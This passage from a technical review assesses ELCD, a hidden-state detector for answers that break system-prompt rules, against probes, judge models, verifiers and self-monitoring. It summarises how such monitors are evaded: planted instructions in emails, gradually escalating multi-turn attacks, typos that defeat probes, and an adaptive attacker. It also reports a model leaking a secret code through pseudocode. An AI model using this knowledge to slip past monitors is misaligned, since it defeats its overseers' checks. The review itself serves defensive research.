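Multi-turn conversations remained difficult for every design. The chosen probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, three times its miss rate for short attacks, even though its training data included multi-turn examples. ELCD's training conversations have a single turn, so it is unknown how ELCD handles a constraint that is broken in a later turn.

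### The same recipe on another model

Ma and colleagues trained a separate network for each of their five backbones. Their results show that the training procedure can be repeated on different models, but not that one trained detector works on all five. Someone who adopts a new backbone has to generate new answers, label them, and train and calibrate a new network. This is little work compared with training a language model, but the result is hard to predict, since ELCD's false-positive rates on the held-out tasks ranged from 10% to 45%.

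The trained network can't be copied to a new model, because hidden states differ between models in length and in what each number represents. Suppose one model stores a signal about compliance in the first number of its state and another stores it in the second. A probe with the weights (1, 0) works on the first model but ignores the signal in the other. Real models spread a signal over thousands of numbers, in directions that depend on the random start of training. Hidden states also differ in scale. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports that, among texts with the same label, the average variance per number was about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model.

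### Translating a probe between models

A probe can sometimes be moved with a translation between the two sets of hidden states. Sadeghi and Becker ran 12,800 neutral texts, mostly ordinary sentences from Wikipedia and their first halves, through pairs of models. For each pair, they fitted a matrix $M$ and an offset $b$ that approximately turn model B's state for a text into model A's. A probe with weights $w$, trained on A, then also gives a score for B:

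$$h_A \approx M h_B + b, \qquad w \cdot h_A \approx (M^\top w)\cdot h_B + w\cdot b.$$

The new weights for model B are $M^\top w$. Fitting $M$ needs no labels, only the same texts run through both models.

When probes for truthfulness and sentiment were moved between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, they kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained directly on the target model. This figure overstates how well the probes transferred, because AUROC is compressed near its maximum. They kept only 65–79% on a scale that measures the distance between the two groups' average scores relative to the spread of the scores.

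Suppose both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and the target model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97. At a threshold that catches 95% of cases, its false-positive rate would be about 16%. A probe moved from another model that keeps 72% of the separation would still have an AUROC of 0.91, but its false-positive rate at 95% detection would be about 39%. A developer who can label a few hundred answers on the new model would probably do better to train a new probe.

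Nobody has reported moving a drift detector this way, though the method should apply to ELCD in principle. Translating every state of an answer and then averaging gives the same result as translating the average, so both halves of ELCD's vector could go through $M$ before they enter the old network. However, Sadeghi and Becker's translation fitted their test texts, which were simple statements and reviews with no system prompt, less well than the neutral texts. Compliance also depends on the relation between an answer and an instruction elsewhere in the conversation, and a translation learned from separate sentences might lose it. Sadeghi and Becker also used the target model's labeled data to choose one setting of the probe, and a developer would still need labeled answers to set a threshold.

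Detectors carry over more easily between closely related models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes from a model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million from the same family, where they were about as accurate as probes trained on that model. *STONIC* (2026), which profiles the values that models express, found that probes for one of its three targets carried over between the base and instruction-tuned versions in all 12 model families it could compare. A developer who installs a minor update to a model may therefore be able to keep the old detector after checking it on some labeled answers.

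A detector can also be reused without retraining by having its original model process the new model's answers, as Rachmil and colleagues did with their surrogates. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested this with five models. When another model had written the text, probes for made-up names and facts usually scored within 0.02 to 0.04 AUC of their normal result. This approach needs no translation and would be easy to test with ELCD, since Ma and colleagues already have answers from five backbones to the same prompts.

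## Attacks and small changes of wording

Ma and colleagues don't report testing ELCD against an attacker who knows the detector exists. Their conflicts are templates that weren't written to evade detection. They expect averaging the answer's hidden states to make ELCD's input "more stable to token-level noise and local phrasing variation", but they don't report testing this either.

The best available evidence comes from four detectors that use hidden states to find attacks. All four take the states before the model answers the latest message, so their error rates can't be used as estimates of ELCD's. But these detectors show what tends to make a classifier trained on hidden states fail, and ELCD may share some of those weaknesses.

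### Instructions planted in outside text

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues built TaskTracker to detect task drift (*Get my drift?*, 2024). In a typical case, a user asks for a summary of an email, and the email contains an instruction to do something else.

TaskTracker first runs the model on the user's task alone and saves the last token's hidden state. It then runs the model again with the email included, saves the last token's state again, and subtracts the first state from the second:

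$$\Delta = h(\text{task and email}) - h(\text{task}).$$

Both runs end with the same request to list the instructions the model is about to carry out, but the model never writes the list. A logistic regression classifies $\Delta$ as clean or drifting. The subtraction should remove much of the state's information about the user's own task, so that one classifier can work for many tasks.

Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the classifier on harmless planted instructions, such as trivia questions and requests for keywords. They tested it on jailbreaks, malicious requests and coding tasks, which they had kept out of training. At the best layer, its AUROC was between 0.994 and 0.999 on all six models.

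The classifier also distinguished instructions from ordinary questions. In one test on Phi-3-mini, the clean texts mentioned a question and answered it in passing, while the poisoned texts told the model to answer the same question. A detector could not have separated the two sets by the question's topic alone. The classifier's AUROC was 0.997 in a late layer but 0.577 in an early one.

The main test used new attacks, but as in training, the researchers inserted the instructions into paragraphs from question-answering datasets. They also tested the classifier on a private collection of about 13,000 examples with longer documents, more languages and subtler phrasing. Its AUROC fell to 0.934 on this collection and recovered to 0.989 only after they retrained it on similar data.

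TaskTracker is designed to detect planted instructions, not to check afterward whether the model broke its system instructions. Abdelnabi and colleagues let the models respond to the planted instructions and used GPT-4 to judge which instructions the models followed. A second version of the detector, which measures how far the hidden state moves in a learned space, gave similar distances whether or not the model followed the instruction. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the detector doesn't have to predict whether an attack will succeed.

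A detector like TaskTracker would have a serious flaw if used for response drift, because it would flag a conflicting request even when the model had answered it in the required JSON. TaskTracker also isn't designed to flag a model that drops the "reasoning" key when nobody has planted an instruction.

However, the distances depend partly on how the model treats an instruction. When Mixtral 8x7B had to summarise old chat logs full of requests, the average distance was 1.15. After the researchers added a forceful warning to ignore any instructions in the logs, the average fell to 0.54, about the same as for clean text (0.55).

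### A harder test on unfamiliar attacks

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tests related probes on a much wider range of data, 168,440 messages from 29 public datasets. The probes classify a user's message as benign or malicious from Llama-3.1-8B's last-layer states, without TaskTracker's subtraction. With a random split, so that every dataset appears in training, a linear probe on the message's last token had an AUROC of 0.998.

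The researchers then left one dataset at a time out of training and tested the probe on it. Only seven datasets contain both benign and malicious messages, which AUROC requires. On these, the average AUROC was 0.81 for the linear probe and between 0.84 and 0.92 for four other designs. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the linear probe detected 38.9% of malicious messages, compared with 97.4% under the random split.

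The probe did particularly badly on two collections of planted instructions, the kind of attack that TaskTracker targets. With the threshold fixed in advance, it correctly classified 21.7% of AgentDojo and 40.4% of BIPIA. Nearly all the examples in both are malicious, so the probe missed most of the attacks.

These results show that success on one set of unseen attacks doesn't guarantee success on another, though they don't measure TaskTracker, whose subtraction might help. ELCD's results on three held-out tasks deserve the same caution, especially since none of those tasks involves an attacker trying to avoid detection.

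### Attacks that build up over a conversation

An attacker may begin with ordinary questions and approach a harmful request gradually, so that each message looks harmless by itself. Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, tries to catch such attacks by following the model's hidden state from turn to turn. Let $v_t$ be the last token's state at user turn $t$. The total distance the state has moved by then is

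$$C_t = \sum_{i=2}^{t} \lVert v_i - v_{i-1} \rVert.$$

The detector combines $v_t$ with $C_t$ and four other measures of movement, such as the size of the latest step. A set of decision trees uses these measures to score each turn, and the detector flags the whole conversation if any turn scores above 0.5.

Kulkarni proposes that an attack passes through several phases, so the state moves further than in a harmless conversation. On synthetic conversations with Gemma 3 27B, adding the five measures raised the detection rate from 76.2% to 93.8%. But $C_t$ grows in every conversation, whatever the content. A detector that used only the five measures, without $v_t$, wrongly flagged 57–74% of harmless conversations.

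The best overall result came from Qwen2.5-32B. On 1,797 held-out conversations from three sources, the detector caught 89.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless conversations. The results for each source are much less even:

| Source | Attacks | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic conversations | 597 | 95.5% | 200 | 2.0% |
| Real chats (LMSYS-Chat-1M) | 166 | 55.3% | 634 | 5.4% |
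| SafeDialBench | 200 | 100% | 0 | none to flag |

The detector caught only slightly more than half of the attacks in real chats. Its perfect score on SafeDialBench is hard to interpret because this source has no harmless conversations, so a detector could catch every attack by recognising the source's style. When Kulkarni removed SafeDialBench from the training data, the detector caught none of the SafeDialBench attacks. Excluding these 200 conversations, the overall detection rate would be about 87%.

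The false alarm rates are also inconsistent. The rates in the table correspond to about 38 false alarms in the 834 harmless conversations, or 4.6%, while the overall rate of 2.4% corresponds to 20. The two sets of figures therefore can't describe the same detector at the same threshold.

When trained only on synthetic conversations, Kulkarni's detector wrongly flagged 99.1% of harmless real chats. ELCD may have a similar problem, because its training conversations are all built from templates. Its normal examples don't include a user message, so ordinary chat would be unfamiliar to it. Kulkarni's detector tracks a conversation instead of judging an answer, so ELCD's false alarm rate may be very different, but a developer should measure it on real traffic before relying on ELCD.

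### What each label should cover

Kulkarni's synthetic data label every turn as benign, pivoting (steering towards a harmful request) or adversarial. In another experiment on these data, Kulkarni replaced the turn labels with a single label for the whole conversation:

| Labels | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One of three labels for each turn | 96–98% | 0.5–2% |
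| One of two labels for the whole conversation | 100% | 50–59% |

This is probably because most attacks begin with harmless requests. One synthetic attack opens with a request for advice on delivery routes and turns to falsified shipping documents only much later. Labeling the whole conversation "attack" also labels the question about routes as an attack, so a detector trained on such labels learns to flag ordinary questions.

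Flagging a conversation whenever one turn scores too high makes the problem worse. If each harmless turn has a probability $p$ of a false alarm, and the turns are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in $n$ turns is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

The held-out conversations have about eight user turns on average. At a false-alarm rate of 10% per turn, 57% of harmless conversations would have at least one false alarm. The per-turn rate would have to be about 0.25% to keep that share below 2%.

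Kulkarni concludes that the three-way labels are essential, but the experiment changes both the number of labels and the amount of text each one covers. It doesn't test two-way labels for each turn, which might work nearly as well. The results better support the conclusion that a label should describe the same text that the detector will score.

Each answer needs its own label for response drift. If a chatbot returns valid JSON four times and prose the fifth time, only the fifth answer is drift. ELCD's data are single-turn, so this problem doesn't arise there, but anyone who extends it to longer conversations could easily make the mistake of giving a whole conversation one label.

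Labels for single sentences would suit a ban on digits but not a minimum length, which only the whole answer can break.

### Typing errors

Small changes not meant as attacks can also defeat a probe. David and colleagues added about three common typing errors to each message. *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, a blog post from their company, Zenity Labs, gives examples such as "accpunt" for "account", "HOw" for "How", and a full stop in place of a question mark.

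The linear probe on the message's last token then caught 85.4% of malicious messages, down from 97.4%, at a false-positive rate of 1% in both cases. Resetting the threshold therefore does not recover the loss. The AUROC, which covers all thresholds, fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

Typing errors rarely changed how the models themselves understood a request. David and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare 594 pairs of answers from three models. In each pair, one answer was to a clean prompt and the other to a mistyped version of it. Claude judged that the model had understood the request in the same way in 94.6% of pairs, including those from a harsher test with an error in every second word.

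A single wrong letter rotated the hidden state of the affected token by an average of 43° to 56°, depending on the model and layer, and left its length nearly unchanged. The effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

The angle limits how much a linear probe's score can change. If a state of length $R$ turns by an angle $\theta$ to become $h'$, and the probe has weights $w$, then

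$$|w\cdot h' - w\cdot h| \le \lVert w\rVert \, \lVert h'-h\rVert = \lVert w\rVert \cdot 2R\sin(\theta/2).$$

An error ten tokens before the end of the message rotated the last token's state by 4.7° on average, moving it about 0.08$R$. Replacing the final question mark with a slash rotated it by 26.4°, moving it about 0.46$R$. A probe that uses only the last token is therefore most sensitive to errors near the end of the message.

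Zenity Labs overstates the effect of a typo when it concludes that one moves a prompt's representation further than a change of meaning does. It compares the typo's 43° to 56° with 34.6°, the average angle between two unrelated prompts, but the two were measured at different positions. The typo's angle was measured at the mistyped token, where a large difference is expected because the two versions contain different text. The 34.6° was measured at the end of the message, so it should be compared with the typo's angle there, which is 4.7°.

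David and colleagues also tested probes that combine the states of several tokens. The table shows how many percentage points detection fell at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Input to the probe | About three errors, mostly near the end | An error in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| All tokens, equal weights | 0.3 | 16.8 |
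| All tokens, learned weights | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| All tokens, highest scores | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Combining tokens almost removed the loss when the errors were close together, but it helped much less when they were spread out. In the spread-out case, weighting all tokens equally did worse than using the last token alone, because half of the words were corrupted and counted as much as the others. The right-hand column is a stress test, since few users make a mistake in every second word.

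A more flexible classifier on the last token was no better than the linear one, with a loss of 12.5 points. Training the linear probe on mistyped messages reduced its loss to 3.7 points. The best remedy for this probe was to add a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and use the state at the end of that text. This reduced the loss to 0.6 points, because the effect of the typing errors had mostly faded by then. The software removes the added text before the model answers.

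### What this suggests for ELCD's joined features

ELCD takes its states from the answer, so a user's typing errors should affect it less. The errors come before the answer, and in a long answer only the first few tokens, not the final one, are close enough to be affected much. Very short answers are more susceptible to these errors.

This holds only if the answer stays the same. When every second word of the prompt had an error, 50% to 76% of the answers were equivalent to the originals, depending on the model and type of prompt. A different answer may comply where the original drifted, or the reverse, so the correct label can change too. Anyone who tests ELCD on mistyped prompts would have to run the verifier again on every new answer.

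Changes in the answer's own wording could matter more. Half of ELCD's input is the final token's state, which resembles the input of the probe that lost 12 points. That state might change noticeably if the model omits a full stop or adds a closing phrase, even when neither affects compliance.

The other half, the average, dilutes an isolated change just as it dilutes a stray digit. But if 50 of an answer's 100 states change by the same amount in the same direction, the average moves by half that amount. If the directions are unrelated, the changes largely cancel and the average moves by only about 7% of that amount. The 16.8-point loss with equal weights suggests that changes caused by typing errors don't cancel well, although David and colleagues leave open whether these changes share a direction.

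Joining the two halves does not guarantee protection from both kinds of change. ELCD's first layer adds up contributions from the whole input, so a disturbance in either half can reach the energy. The network might learn to rely on the more stable half, but only if the training data contain such disturbances. The comparison of the final state, the average and both together used unaltered answers, so it doesn't show whether joining them gives this protection.

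An easy direct test would be to make small edits to ELCD's test answers, keep the edited answers for which the verifier's finding stays the same, and recompute the false-positive rate. The fixed text that helped David and colleagues' probe might also help ELCD. The software could add this text after the finished answer and use the hidden state at the end of the text instead of the state at the answer's final token.

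### Combining several layers

ELCD uses only the last layer, so anything that weakens the signal there affects its whole input. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes Sentinel, a detector that combines several layers and is meant to catch harmful prompts before the model answers. (These are not the Liu and colleagues whose energy formula ELCD uses.)

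The researchers train a small network for each layer on the hidden state of the last prompt token. Neighbouring layers contain much the same information, so the researchers keep only a few layers whose networks respond differently to attacks. A logistic regression then combines the networks' outputs. They argue that a jailbreak may weaken the signal in later layers while leaving it intact in the middle ones.

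Liu, He and colleagues report that Sentinel was over 94% accurate under the attacks they tested, across seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The accuracy of ordinary moderation fell below 70%. Accuracy combines missed attacks and false alarms, so a developer can't work out from this figure how many harmless prompts Sentinel would block. Some of the training examples also look easy. One pair consists of a question about manufacturing illegal drugs and a question about grilling salmon, and a probe could tell them apart by subject alone.

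Abdelnabi and colleagues include some attacks designed with knowledge of the detector, but they caution that no earlier defence against prompt injection had proved immune to attackers who adapt to it.

Sentinel recognises harmful prompts, which is a different task from checking a finished answer, so its results can't show that more layers would help ELCD. TaskTracker gives a more specific reason to try other layers. Its AUROC fell from 0.994 in a middle layer to 0.933 in the last layer on Llama-3-70B, and from 0.994 to 0.972 on Llama-3-8B. On Mistral-7B, the last layer was as good as any other tested. The best layer for ELCD may therefore also depend on the language model.

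Joining more layers would make ELCD's network much larger. With four layers of Llama-2-7B, the input would have 32,768 numbers and the network's first layer would have about 8.4 million parameters, but there would still be only 2,240 training examples. Sentinel trains a separate small network for each layer and combines only their scores. This approach would add far fewer parameters to the final step and let a developer drop any layer that doesn't help.

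## When reading hidden states is better than reading the text

The case for a latent detector, which uses hidden states instead of text, depends on four claims: that filters on the request cannot show whether the answer complies, that checks on the answer's text are too narrow or too slow, that hidden states carry the information needed to recognise a violation, and that developers can get labeled examples to train on. Ma and colleagues rely on all four for ELCD, but each is only partly true.

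### What a filter on the request can do

A filter on the request runs before the model answers, so it can't check the answer, but it doesn't have to block the request. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) had language models check each request for a conflict with the system prompt. When a model found one, the software added a warning after the user's message and then generated the answer. A false alarm therefore adds an unnecessary warning but doesn't block the answer. Of 541 conflicts over rules such as capital letters, word counts and JSON, the three models they tested detected between 98.2% and 99.6%.

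Some violations still get past this kind of check. In a test described by Kariyappa and Suh, the system prompt contains a secret access code and forbids the model to reveal it. The user asks for pseudocode that describes the system instructions. The model wrote in its reasoning that the code must not appear in the answer, but then included it in the pseudocode. A warning might not help when the model has already stated the rule. A check on the answer would catch the leak, though a simple text search for the code would be enough in this case.

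### How reliable judge models are

A verifier can count words, but it can't measure whether a reply is friendly. For rules such as "be friendly", a developer can use a judge model, a language model that takes the rule and the answer as input and outputs whether the answer complies.

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared judge models with human labels. On instructions that test obedience to a system prompt, Gemini-3-Pro recognised broken constraints with an F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.74 for people who had not produced the labels. Small models did much worse, with Llama-3.1-8B scoring 0.36 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.22. About a quarter of all the constraints in the benchmark were broken, so a program that called every constraint broken would score about 0.4.

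Overall accuracy doesn't show this weakness. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *MCJudgeBench*, asked judges to mark 653 constraints as met, partly met or not met. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 85.8% right, but answering "met" every time would have got 85.0%. The judges often gave full credit for constraints that were only partly met. Their verdicts also varied over five runs with random sampling, on 2.9% of constraints for the most consistent judge and 35.4% for the least consistent, a model with three billion parameters.

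In a more favourable result, *SEQUOR* (2026) reports that models reliably distinguish answers written to satisfy a constraint from answers written to violate it. But deliberate violations are probably easier to notice than accidental ones. Similarly, the probes of Heo and colleagues did better on plainly wrong answers than on subtly wrong ones.

The kind of rule matters too. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found judges unreliable on length limits, with a false-positive rate above 18%. Code can check those limits exactly. On rules about meaning, the judge's agreement with people (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.72. It rose to 0.85 in a setup that kept the judge separate from the model that wrote the answer.

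Judges cover the rules that verifiers can't, so text checks as a group are broad enough. A better argument for reading hidden states is that a judge must be large to work well.

### What hidden states add to the text

Even an accurate latent detector may add little to what a developer could learn from the text. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this difference for factual errors. They first trained a predictor on everything available without hidden states, including the prompt, the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. They then added the score of a hidden-state probe and measured the gain in AUROC:

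$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(\text{other signals} + \text{hidden states}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{other signals}).$$

In one task, the model must give the catalogue number of a software weakness or an attack technique, and an answer counts as an error if it contains a number that doesn't exist. The other is a multiple-choice test on cybersecurity.

| Task and model | Other signals | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
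|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue numbers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Catalogue numbers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

A probe with an AUROC above 0.9 added almost nothing on catalogue numbers, where there was little room for improvement and looking up the number in the catalogue would have settled every case. The probe was more useful on the multiple-choice test, where no simple lookup exists.

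For detecting broken system constraints, hidden states are more likely to save computation than to supply missing evidence. This holds even for rules that no program can check, such as a friendly tone, because whether a reply is friendly depends on the reply, which anyone can read. Detecting wrong answers is different because the text may give no sign of the error, while the hidden states may reflect the model's uncertainty.

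### The verifier objection

ELCD learns from labels that a verifier produces. For each of its eight families of constraints, a developer could run the verifier on the answer instead of using the detector. Ma and colleagues describe the verifier as "not available during inference", which is a choice they made for their experiment. A program that can parse JSON during training can also do so in a live service.

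ELCD's own test treats the verifier's findings as the right answers, so the verifier would score perfectly and ELCD could at best tie with it. ELCD could beat the verifier only on a test scored against human labels, and only if the verifier's mistakes were irregular enough for training to average them out.

ELCD's labeling method needs a verifier, so it doesn't work for rules that have none, such as keeping a friendly tone. ELCD is least needed for rules that do have a verifier, because the verifier can check the text directly.

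A defender of ELCD could reply that the verifier is just an easy way to get training examples. If a network learned from JSON, digits and word counts the general signs that an answer breaks its system prompt, it could recognise an unfriendly reply without having seen one in training. This would be very useful, and ELCD's design doesn't rule it out.

The reply needs evidence from rules that code can't check. A good test would train ELCD on the eight families, fix the threshold, and apply it to rules about tone or role, with people labeling the answers. It would include many cases where the model followed the rule despite a conflicting request, so that detecting the conflict wouldn't be enough. It would also train a text classifier on the same examples. The three held-out tasks from *IHEval* don't provide this evidence, because programs can grade those answers too. The probes of Balp-Straffon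 and colleagues mostly failed to carry over even between checkable categories.

Labels for a tone rule can come from people or from a large judge model. Wen and colleagues recruited 22 students and had two of them assess each answer that a script couldn't grade. Cohen's kappa between the first judgements was 0.67, so even people disagree fairly often. A large judge model could label examples more cheaply, and a latent detector trained on its verdicts would imitate the judge quickly but repeat many of its mistakes. But a developer can also use such labels to train a text classifier, so having them doesn't by itself favour hidden states.

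The objection is weaker for a company that hosts chatbots for thousands of customers, each of whom writes rules in ordinary language. Programs may be able to check many of those rules, but nobody will write one for each rule. A single detector that worked for new rules would be valuable there, but so would a text guard such as DynaGuard, which takes the rule as part of its input.

### One JSON rule and one tone rule

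Suppose a developer requires that answers to a program be JSON with the keys "answer" and "reasoning", and that answers to customers be friendly. The table compares four ways of checking these two rules.

| | Verifier | Judge model | Fine-tuned text guard | Latent detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the JSON rule | exact if the code is right | fairly good, but misses details | unknown for this rule alone | unknown for this rule alone |
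| Accuracy on the tone rule | can't check it | lower than on format rules | untested on tone specifically | ELCD untested |
| Cost per answer | almost nothing | a large model reads the conversation and writes a verdict | the same with a smaller model | a small network, sometimes with another pass through the model |
| Explanation of a flag | the test that failed | a written reason, possibly wrong | a verdict, with a reason if trained to give one | a number |
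| Access required | text | text | text | hidden states |

For the JSON rule, the verifier is the better choice on every row. Its code still needs testing, since Balp-Straffon and colleagues had to revise 19 of their 41 verifiers. But fixing a parser is much easier than retraining a detector. ELCD was trained on this exact rule, but Ma and colleagues report only combined results for all eight families.

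Three candidates remain for the tone rule. Wen and colleagues found that judges do better on format and numbers than on style, where they fall furthest behind people. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) sensibly uses code to check formatting and wording, and a judge to check rules about meaning and business policy. Its judge, GPT-4o-mini, had an agreement score of 0.82 with human annotators, compared with 0.94 among the annotators themselves. A judge is the easiest option to start with for a developer who has no labeled examples.

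Text guards and latent detectors are harder to rank. Whitening beat DynaGuard on most of the models Rachmil and colleagues tried, but whitening had examples of every policy category. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that probes recognised harmful prompts better than much larger language models did, but notes that those models had not been fine-tuned for the test data and their instructions had not been optimised.

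The main weakness of a latent detector is that its flags are hard to explain. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) note that single numbers in a hidden state rarely correspond to recognisable concepts, so a probe's weights don't give a readable reason for a flag. They translate the states into features that often have a plain description, such as a topic, then build a small logical rule from a few of them. On 24 classification tasks with Gemma-2-9B, these rules averaged 80.5% accuracy with about four features each, compared with 81.7% for a probe on all 16,000 features. The best probe on raw states was more accurate than either but had no readable rule.

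Readable rules can also expose shortcuts in a dataset. If ELCD's network had mostly learned to detect a second instruction, a readable rule might show this, but an energy of −0.97 does not.

### Running cost

If the software that runs the model exposes its hidden states during generation, ELCD only adds the work of averaging them and running its small network once. On Llama-2-7B, that network needs about 2.1 million multiplications per answer, while the language model needs roughly seven billion for every token it processes. The software can keep a running total and the latest state instead of storing all the states.

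Spanioli and David measured how much this kind of monitoring slows down a language model. With 1,000 of their classifiers running at once inside vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, the system kept 97–98% of its normal throughput. Their classifiers differ from ELCD's network, so the figure doesn't apply exactly to ELCD, but it makes a large slowdown unlikely.

If the states are not exposed, the whole conversation has to go through the model once more. Ma and colleagues write the total cost as

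$$C_{\mathcal{M}}(T) + O(T_r d),$$

where $C_{\mathcal{M}}(T)$ is one pass over all $T$ tokens of the conversation, $T_r$ is the length of the answer and $d$ is the length of a hidden state. The pass should be much faster than generating the answer, but Ma and colleagues give no measured times.

They point out that even this version avoids generating more text or calling an external judge. But a judge doesn't have to generate text either, because the application can add a short question to the conversation and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. If the server has kept the intermediate results it computed while generating the answer, it only needs to process the question's tokens, which takes less computation than running the entire conversation again. ELCD therefore clearly takes less computation only when the hidden states are already available. Otherwise its advantage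 would have to be accuracy, which is plausible for a small model that judges badly when asked.

### Streaming and access

ELCD can't score an answer until the model has finished generating it. At 50 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds. A chat application that waits for the score would show nothing during that time, instead of streaming the first words almost immediately.

This delay is a problem for tone rules, where a latent detector might be useful, because they mostly apply to conversations with people, who expect to see the answer as the model writes it. A program that needs JSON can usually wait, but a verifier can already check JSON.

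*AERIC* (2026) avoids the wait by scoring hidden states during generation. At each token it uses only the current state, a stored summary of the prompt's states and its own earlier scores, and it smooths the scores over time. It looks for harmful dialogue, where an early warning is valuable. It would not remove the wait when checking for a missing JSON key or a minimum length, because those failures can't be confirmed until the answer ends. An application could also display the answer and replace it if ELCD flags it, which may be acceptable for a reply that is too long but not for one that reveals a secret.

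Customers who use a model through an API exchange only text with the provider and never receive the model's hidden states, so only the provider can run ELCD on it. A customer could instead read the hidden states of an open-weight surrogate, as Rachmil and colleagues did, but a text guard of similar size costs about the same to run and needs no hidden states.

### What to do with a flagged answer

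Besides rejecting a flagged answer, regenerating it or sending it to a person, Ma and colleagues suggest passing it to a stronger verifier.

Rejection loses many good answers when drift is rare. Regeneration works better when the reminder includes the specific error. For example, if a verifier finds that the "reasoning" key is missing, the application can put that in the reminder. ELCD gives only a number, so the reminder has to repeat all the rules.

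A detector that needs little compute but is imprecise suits a cascade, in which a judge checks the answers the detector flags. One example combines ELCD's result on Mistral-7B, with 100 drifting answers among 10,000, and a hypothetical judge that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of compliant answers. The example assumes that the detector and the judge make unrelated mistakes.

| | Answers the judge reads | Violations caught | False alarms | Correct flags |
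|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 10,000 | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| ELCD, then judge | 359 | about 86 | about 26 | about 76% |

The cascade loses about four violations, but it cuts the judge's work by 96% and avoids nearly all of its false alarms. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the judge may misclassify the same answers that ELCD does. The judge also can't catch a violation that ELCD has missed.

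Researchers have tested cascades on related problems. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) combined probes with prompted and fine-tuned language models to find high-stakes conversations. Kramár and colleagues cite a misuse detection system that kept most of a language model's performance while using little more compute than the probe alone.

Human review is the slowest option. It makes sense when an answer can wait, as with a draft email, and when a mistake would have serious consequences. Reviewers' decisions also give the developer labels from real traffic, including for tone rules, but the developer can't find out what the detector misses if reviewers see only flagged answers.

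### Asking the model to check itself

The monitors that Kariyappa and Suh tested need neither training nor hidden states. The input monitor is a second copy of the model that checks the request for a conflict while the first copy begins to answer. If it finds one, the software discards the unfinished answer and starts again with a warning. The output monitor runs after the draft is complete. It prompts the model to check whether the draft breaks a higher-ranked instruction and, if so, to rewrite it.

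The idea came from a small experiment with Gemma-4-31B. The system prompt required English, and the user asked for French after a number of unrelated exchanges. The model answered in English 61.7% of the time after one unrelated exchange and never after eight. But when asked directly, it identified both the conflicting request and the broken rule almost every time.

In the main test, the researchers placed up to eight unrelated exchanges between the system prompt and the conflicting request. The output monitor reduced violations of rules on format, length and wording by 81–99%, depending on the model. A fixed reminder after the user's message, without any detection, also reduced them sharply.

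The table shows how often each monitor noticed a conflict, and how often it gave a needless warning about a compatible request.

| Model | Input monitor, conflicts noticed | Needless warnings | Output monitor, conflicts noticed | Needless warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.6% | 0.2% | 97.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.2% | 12.2% | 88.7% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.3 | 99.4% | 2.4% | 96.7% | 0.0% |

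These rates can't be compared with ELCD's, because even the output monitor's figures measure whether it detected a conflict in the request, not a violation in the answer. The count of needless warnings also excludes warnings that a judge considered defensible.

Self-monitoring adds more response time than ELCD should. On compatible requests to Gemma, the median response time rose from 46.8 seconds to 54.8 with the input monitor (17%) and to 69.4 with the output monitor (48%). No answer needed rewriting in that test, so a flagged answer would take even longer. The share of compatible requests that Gemma answered correctly barely changed, from 98.4% to 97.9% with the input monitor and 98.3% with the output monitor.

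The method suits customers of closed models, who can send the extra prompts themselves. It is less promising for the small models that ELCD uses as backbones. Qwen2.5-1.5B is unlikely to judge its own answers well, since the 7B version does so badly in Wen and colleagues' tests, yet ELCD's false-positive rate on it was 6.45%. A latent detector is probably most useful for a small self-hosted model that exposes its hidden states and has to follow rules that no program can check, though ELCD has not been tested on such rules.

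Kariyappa and Suh also tested their monitors against an attacker that saw each answer and revised its request up to eight times. On GPT-5.3, the input monitor reduced successful attacks by 45% and the output monitor by 30%. The output monitor often failed to flag the bad answer. The input monitor flagged nearly all the attacks that still succeeded, but the model complied despite the warning. Refusing the flagged requests would have stopped most of those attacks, but would also have blocked harmless conflicting requests.
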